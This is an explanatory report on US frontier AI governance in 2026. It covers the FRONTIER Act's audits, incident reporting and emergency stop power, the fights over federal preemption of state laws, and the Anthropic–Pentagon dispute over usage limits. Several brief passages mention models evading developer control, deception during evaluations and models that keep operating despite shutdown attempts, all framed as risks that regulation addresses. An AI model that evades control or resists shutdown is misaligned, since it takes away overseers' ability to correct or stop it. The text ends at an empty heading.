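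Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order, according to Newsday, but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also praised the order.

PPC Land cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who said that before Trump signed the order, he put off a version with 90 days of access after industry figures, including David Sacks, objected. If so, some of them saw harm in even a voluntary review. They may have doubted that companies could refuse, or expected a law to follow. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

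The September accord relies on auditors instead of government tests. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". The accord allows for later regulation, but a company could drop its auditors without breaking any law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed cross-party alternative, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of their longer June draft, the Great American AI Act.

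The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends on a narrow definition of catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
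- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The bill's definition does not cover bias, disinformation or lost jobs, which Biden's 2023 order listed alongside security risks. A Republican can therefore sponsor the bill without endorsing the parts of Biden's order that the party disliked most. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

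The duties increase with the developer's size. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Also publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor each year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
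| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Also hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

An operation is a single step of arithmetic. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ of them, and 10,000 such chips would take nearly four months.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run the system and could raise the thresholds for computing and money but not lower them. That protects smaller companies from a regulator who wants to regulate more companies, which probably reassures Republicans. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

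#### Audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Each year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. For the largest companies, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months. The Act is a compromise on what auditors should check. Companies would write their own frameworks, as Ball proposed, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements for them, which partly provides the binding government standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted.

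The verifiers' standard would be hard to apply. A company meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.5 percent, and nobody can currently measure that chance so precisely. Verifiers would propose their own methods when applying for a licence, so two of them could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

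The developer picks its own verifier, so it has a reason to pick a lenient one. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned the company and proposed an adequate remedy. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct.

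The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Such incidents include stolen weights and loss of control. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill has no general exception for tests. Developers would not have to report deception that evaluators deliberately provoked, but they would have to report a loss of control even during a test. The bill does not define "loss of control".

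The bill does not make developers wait for permission. A developer can publish its safety report on the day of release, and large developers register by filing a statement and paying a fee. The bill also does not require developers to give the government early access to their models, which is the main thing Trump's order provides for, so the two complement each other more than they compete.

#### The power to stop a model

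The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
2. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest.
3. If the secretary replaces it that day with a final order, which requires written findings, the final order lasts until 14 July.
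4. Each renewal adds up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Companies could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. While a provisional order was in force, they could ordinarily challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. Anyone who defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

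The section also restricts the executive branch. Federal officials, "including the President", could use only this procedure to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Trump administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model without any such law. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials making a similar demand on this ground would have to state their reasons and notify Congress within three days. A Democrat can support the section because it lets the government stop a dangerous model, and a Republican can support it because it protects companies from improvised orders. The restriction might constrain a determined president less than it appears to, because he could cite a different danger.

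### How the rival bills compare

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* and Crowell & Moring describe several of the plans other legislators have drawn up. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, well before the incidents that prompted most of this year's bills.

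| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Enforcer and penalty | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, then company size | Publish plans, report incidents, accept audits | Commerce Department, and federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day for most violations | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Training that cost over $100 million in computing and, for systems offered to others, $500 million in revenue from them | Keep the ability to shut the system down | Homeland Security secretary, who could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Moran (R), Lieu (D) |
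| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Unpublished as of September | Reduce the harms of their models, according to reported drafts | Legal responsibility for companies; enforcer unpublished as of September | Thune and Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) |
| SAFE AI Act | AI models, and software for bypassing their safety controls | Testing and verification; a ban on the bypass software | NIST would lead the testing | Warner (D) |
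| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal testing before deployment | Energy Department; at least $1 million a day | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI more generally | Do not build superintelligence; pause advanced development | The pause lasts until a new federal safety agency exists | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |

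The sponsors disagree less than the number of bills suggests. Hawley and Blumenthal would act before a model's release, while Lieu and Moran want a way to shut it down afterwards. Congress could do both and add the FRONTIER Act's incident reports. Hawley has also joined Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. These proposals would mostly fit into one statute if their sponsors could agree on who should enforce it, but they currently assign that work to several departments.

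The Sanders and Casar bill is much harder to combine with the others. Crowell & Moring report that its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating despite human attempts to shut it down. Some existing models have shown at least one of these abilities. The "superintelligence" ban would apply to products already in use if meeting one criterion were enough, but it might come too late to achieve its sponsors' aims if a model had to meet them all. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, plans a separate measure to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

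### Preemption as the main bargaining point

For legislators who dislike regulation, the one large benefit of a federal law is an end to separate state rules. They therefore made preemption of those rules a condition of their votes.

Congress first tried to block state AI laws without offering a federal safety law in exchange. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin is weak evidence of how senators would vote on a narrower measure, because even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost.

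Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

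Butler is right that the order could not do so by itself, but a state can still weaken its law under pressure. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC also disputed the commission's authority to decide this.

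The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 proposed a more conventional bargain, in which frontier developers would take on safety duties in return for a three-year limit on state laws. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan had co-written it. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the limit, which they feared technology companies would use in court to attack state measures well beyond frontier safety.

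Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with a narrower preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who had been concerned about the draft, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

| Version | Which state laws would give way | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | State AI laws in general | Ten years |
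| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of frontier models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New obligations on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws weaker than the federal one | Full text not released by late November |

The July clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but it would be permanent. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, set terms for their own purchases, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft also protected employees who report dangers. The July bill does not, but state rules protecting them would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas the clause covers.

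The July text would probably cause trouble because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" without defining "new". The word could refer to laws that states pass later, or to any duty beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, because it names laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed as the clause's targets, but a judge might decide otherwise.

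State laws could also lapse before most of the federal duties took their place. Preemption has no delayed start, so it would apparently begin when the president signed the bill, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. The first verification could come even later, because the further year allowed for it would start only after the under secretary had written the rules and licensed a verifier.

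Trahan's November outline took the opposite approach, making the federal law a minimum that states could exceed ("floor preemption"). Lau and colleagues reported that her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, and that she may advance it without Obernolte.

If a federal law sets a minimum standard and allows stricter state laws, someone has to decide which state laws are stricter, and many will be stricter only in part. Utah's proposed HB 286, which failed this year, would have given large developers 15 days to report an incident, much longer than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. But it would also have required child-protection plans for some chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. A court could compare a law like this with the federal law as a whole or provision by provision, and the two methods could produce different results.

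### Is voluntary access enough?

The administration argues for voluntary testing on the grounds that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden developers with rules. A classified framework can also change faster than a statute. The NSA can revise its threshold as models improve, whereas lowering the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, though not raising it, would require another vote in Congress. And developers have largely cooperated so far, starting with the testing agreements of 2024.

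Supporters of a mandate doubt that this cooperation will last under commercial pressure. If two developers are about to release similar models and only one waits 30 days for the government, the other can win over its rival's customers in the meantime. Each may be willing to wait if the other does, but under a voluntary scheme neither can be sure the other will. A legal duty could therefore suit even the companies that would have cooperated anyway.

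Purser argues that oversight gets harder as models improve. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing", she told the Associated Press. That is a good reason to give outsiders more access, but outsiders may not understand the models any better than their developers do. Elizabeth Warren argued that Huang's conduct in the Nvidia scandal showed why technology executives cannot police themselves. His case concerned a personal relationship and chip exports, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic or Google test their models.

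The dispute is partly about what the access is for. If the aim is to learn what a new model can do and warn hospitals or banks, a voluntary scheme may work well while every leading developer takes part. It works much less well if officials find something dangerous and the company wants to release the model anyway. The order doesn't provide for that case, so officials must rely on persuasion or find some other legal authority. The best argument for a statute is therefore about what happens after a bad test result, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power addresses more directly than its audits do.

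The companies' position remains unclear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in June that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", which is compatible with a federal law but does not commit the company to any particular one. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for federal law to override state rules. Developers may prefer a binding federal statute to the current arrangement mainly because it would do this, and a version that left stricter state laws in place could lose some of their support.

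### Is one national rule worth losing state protections?

Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. At a debate on 1 December, he argued that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information that companies could use to do so. He expects small businesses to suffer most, and some services to withdraw from states with difficult requirements.

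CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. He also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most of those 131 laws in place because they have little to do with catastrophic risk. The argument about small businesses is also a poor fit for the bill, since few of them will ever train a model with 10²⁶ operations.

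A narrower version of the industry's case is more convincing. A frontier developer usually offers the same model nationwide and cannot easily train a separate one for each state. If California and New York required different audits of that model, the company would have to pass both. One state with strict requirements could in effect set the rule for the country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. The duplicated work matters more if it occupies the few people able to evaluate frontier models.

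Some Republicans defend state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, the Utah state representative who wrote HB 286, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches while Congress does nothing. His bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June he beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. One local race cannot show that voters chose him for his AI policy, but opposing the White House on this issue evidently did not stop him from winning.

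Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, the length set in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose preemption never expires. At the same debate, he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides the work in much the same way, but it would displace the core of his own Utah bill, which required published safety plans and incident reports.

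Others object to losing state protections before they know whether the federal replacement will work. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". If a commerce secretary set weak minimum requirements and licensed lenient verifiers, no state could compensate with stricter rules of its own.

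The July bill partly meets this concern by letting state attorneys general sue developers over most of its reporting and audit duties and collect penalties. The country would have a single rule that many officials could enforce, so a passive federal attorney general could not make those duties meaningless. However, state attorneys general could not issue emergency orders or raise the standard that verifiers apply.

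Butler offered a different compromise at the December debate. Congress would find the strongest protections that states have adopted and match them, and courts would resolve any direct conflicts in the ordinary way. A strong enough federal law would leave states with little reason to add to it. But this compromise depends on Republicans accepting national rules as strict as those of the most demanding states, and many of them want preemption to avoid such rules.

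### Which differences are open to bargaining?

Differences over amounts and deadlines are the easiest to settle because no one has to give up a principle. The administration, for example, cut the access period in its own order. Legislators could choose a reporting deadline between 72 hours and 15 days, or adjust the revenue thresholds, fines and frequency of audits. These changes would affect how many companies the law covers and how much it costs them.

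Preemption looks harder to compromise on, because on any one subject a stricter state law either survives or does not. Partial uniformity does little for a developer if one large state can still add its own audit. Congress can still find a compromise by treating subjects differently or by limiting when preemption applies. It could set one national format for incident reports, where duplication helps nobody, and let states demand more from auditors. It could also delay preemption until the first verifiers were at work, or let it expire unless Congress renewed it. Either timing change would reduce what states risk by giving up their laws and still give companies at least some years under one rule.

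Once Democrats take the House majority in January, Trahan may be able to pass her version there without Obernolte. But her party will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and the president must sign the bill. If she leaves out the national rule that Republicans and industry most want, she will have to offer them something else. The July bill's limits on the president's power to stop a model might appeal to developers, but Trump has an obvious reason to dislike them.

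Negotiators are least likely to agree on whether companies should build superintelligence at all, since Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is more negotiable than its permanent ban. The pause would end when a safety agency exists, and Congress could negotiate the agency's powers or how long developers should wait for it. But a legislator who dropped the permanent ban in exchange for the agency would give up the bill's main purpose.

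## Who decides how the armed forces may use a company's AI model?

The FRONTIER Act would do little to limit military use, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. The limits come from contracts, company policies, Defense Department rules and a few statutes. In 2026 Anthropic and the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went to court over what the government may do to a supplier that insists on its own limits.

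### How a model gets into military systems

Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence contractors also build Claude into their own products. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

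Once a model is running on the department's systems, its developer has little control over it. Anthropic, for example, can't see what the department's users type into its model, Claude, and it can't alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new version and offer it as a replacement. Cloud companies and the department test each new version before approving it.

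A developer can still limit the model by training it to refuse certain tasks or by writing a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts by contract. By January 2026 the policy for Claude's military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

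The department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. Some defences of ships and bases are exempt because they have to react to incoming missiles faster than a person can.

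No statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The defense secretary can rewrite the directive, and the fiscal 2024 defense bill only requires him to tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

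On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This objection could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Federal agencies can, for example, buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A model might be able to follow millions of people through such records, which human analysts could not do. Anthropic was objecting to surveillance that might be entirely legal, so a promise to obey the law could not resolve its objection.

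Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, thought the company wanted a say in military operations. According to his court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack could hardly wait for a company's approval. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

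Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February, Amodei said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

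At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He told everyone who does business with the military to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

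The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page justification on 2 March, and Hegseth issued the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It's hard to see why he would do this if he believed Anthropic might sabotage its own model. He may have wanted the best model available and regarded the designation as leverage.

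### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code, based on a 2010 law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
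| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or other manipulation |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
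| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation stands |

The D.C. Circuit and the California court ruled differently partly because they applied different statutes. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. He held that this training was manipulation and that a supplier's good intentions do not matter under the 2018 Act. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower statute, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

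The two courts also saw the facts differently. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The California judge, Rita Lin, looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's comparison of the rulings, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the appeals court considered it sufficient that the company trains the model and could supply updates.

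On that reasoning the Act could apply to almost any frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, another law firm's analysis, points out that officials could now use a tool meant for hostile or compromised suppliers against American companies whose restrictions hinder the government. The secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the judges seem unlikely to examine such findings very closely. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, when they refused in April to suspend the designation, they said they did not want to manage the department's AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

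Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in September. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading fits the dispute better, since a saboteur hides his changes to a product, while Anthropic had put its limits in a contract and argued about them openly for months. But "manipulate" is a broad word, and Katsas's reading of it is not absurd.

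On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

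In the meantime the department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other agencies can still use it. In April, while the department was removing Claude, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The June memorandum

Trump put much of the department's position into general policy on 5 June, while both cases were pending. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can do any of the following to an AI system on which their missions depend:

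- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A remote switch or a secret update would clearly break this rule, and few people in either party would defend one. A usage policy like Anthropic's is harder to classify. It doesn't let the company disable anything, but the company could sue or refuse to renew the contract if the customer violated the policy. Refusals that a developer trains into a model before delivery are also hard to classify, because they may prevent a use even though the government knew about them and approved the model.

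As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year for reasons such as testing, operational need or sharing intelligence about threats, but its head must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers. The waivers probably exist because agencies don't want to lose a model like Mythos over a dispute about contract terms.

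Termination is still a milder penalty than Hegseth's, because it ends the government's own business with a company but doesn't require thousands of other firms to cut all ties with it. The memorandum also orders agencies to make it easier to adopt models from several vendors, which would weaken any single supplier's bargaining position without punishing any company.

On surveillance, the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It doesn't address Anthropic's point that some lawful surveillance may have become dangerous. On weapons, it requires Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

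In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accused the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026) viewed it more favorably in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, seeing it and that month's order on testing as the start of a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both readings have some basis in the text. Trump demanded that AI systems be reliable and controllable, but he mostly left the agencies that use them to decide what this requires. He also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

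### Should commanders decide within the law?

Supporters of the department's view appeal to democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss Amodei. They also argue that a company that makes missiles does not approve their targets. If each AI supplier adds its own limits, an officer has to know which model is running and what its maker forbids, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses after the military has come to rely on its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

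Democrats in office have also treated these limits as the government's to set. A framework that Biden's White House issued with his 2024 memorandum listed the uses of AI that national security agencies had to avoid, and it left the decisions to officials. But it set more limits than Trump has, and Biden did not try to punish a supplier for wanting different ones.

The argument is strongest against the proposed phone call for exceptions. A commander who needs a company's permission during an attack has lost some control of the operation, even if the company is reasonable. The argument is weaker against the limits themselves. If Hegseth had many other vendors, as he told Amodei, Anthropic could not seize a veto, because the department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

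Limiting a model to "any lawful use" is also a weak restriction, because the department writes the main rules on autonomous weapons and can change them after a supplier has signed. The supplier therefore agrees in advance to whatever rules the department writes later. This may be acceptable when the supplier trusts the department, but it gives the public little protection if that trust is misplaced.

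### May a supplier refuse?

One argument for letting a company refuse is that it has tested its model more than any general has. Anthropic told the department that its limits on Claude came from understanding how the models fail, "not second-guessing" military expertise. An engineer who thinks a bridge cannot carry tanks should say so, and should be free not to sell it for that purpose. By refusing, a company can also warn the public about a use that the law does not yet adequately cover. Few Americans would have heard of this surveillance question if Anthropic had signed.

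Support for Anthropic crosses party lines. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief from 17 former officials of Republican and Democratic administrations, who argued that the ruling will discourage developers from building safeguards. The five it names, among them Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, held their best-known posts under Democrats, so this brief alone is modest evidence of Republican support. Other evidence is stronger. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, joined a brief for Anthropic in March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The conservative National Review called the designation "plain old bullying" in *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The first President Bush appointed Henderson,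 the dissenting judge.

Fifteen outside groups filed briefs for Anthropic in the appeals court, including retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer filed one for the government. Anthropic's supporters did not all defend the same thing. A person can believe that the government must not blacklist a critic and still think that Anthropic should have signed.

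The dispute strongly supports giving companies a right to refuse without punishment. The government had never recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the quarrel, and Hegseth announced his conclusion before his officials had written down their reasons. But that right does not settle how the military uses AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day Anthropic was shut out. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. If another company will allow what Anthropic forbids, the refusal protects Anthropic's conscience and reputation more than it protects Americans from surveillance.

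Relying on companies would also be awkward, because their politics may change. Suppose a developer refused to let the armed forces use its model to defend Taiwan, because it wanted to sell in China. Many people who admired Anthropic's stand would find this refusal outrageous, even though both companies would be exercising the same right.

### Should Congress write the limits?

Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and outlast a change of defense secretary. The Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces and control their spending. A statute would also have helped both sides in this dispute. If Congress had already banned the surveillance that worried Anthropic, a promise to allow "all lawful uses" would not have covered that surveillance. The department could have used one standard clause for every vendor, and Anthropic would have had one less reason to refuse the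 clause.

Members of both parties have supported limits on the government's use of AI and personal data. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill to bar funding for any AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In April 2024 the House passed a bill by Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The vote was 219–199, with many Republicans and Democrats on each side. Neither bill became law.

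Davidson's bill would have closed one route to mass surveillance without mentioning AI. This is probably easier than defining "mass surveillance", since analysing a thousand people's records might be a routine investigation or the start of much wider surveillance. Writing a rule for autonomous weapons is harder still, because requiring a person to approve every shot would disable missile defences that both parties want. Anthropic's objection also depended on how reliable Claude was in early 2026, and a statute could not easily keep up with changes in reliability. Congress might do better to require proof of reliability before the department uses a system, and leave the tests to experts.

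So far, Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence bill for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports help the committees notice policy changes but do not prevent them.

The fiscal 2027 defence bill is the obvious place for any stronger measure, but negotiators have not yet published its final text. In mid-November the bill was still tied to a dispute over the size of the defence budget. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected negotiators to settle both issues together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

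Democrats will have more influence over next year's bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Adam Smith of Washington and Jack Reed of Rhode Island are in line to chair the two armed services committees from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) adds that Democrats have promised close oversight of the Pentagon's contracts. They can call Hegseth and Michael to testify without Republican votes, but they cannot enact binding limits alone.

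### Nuclear weapons and the rest

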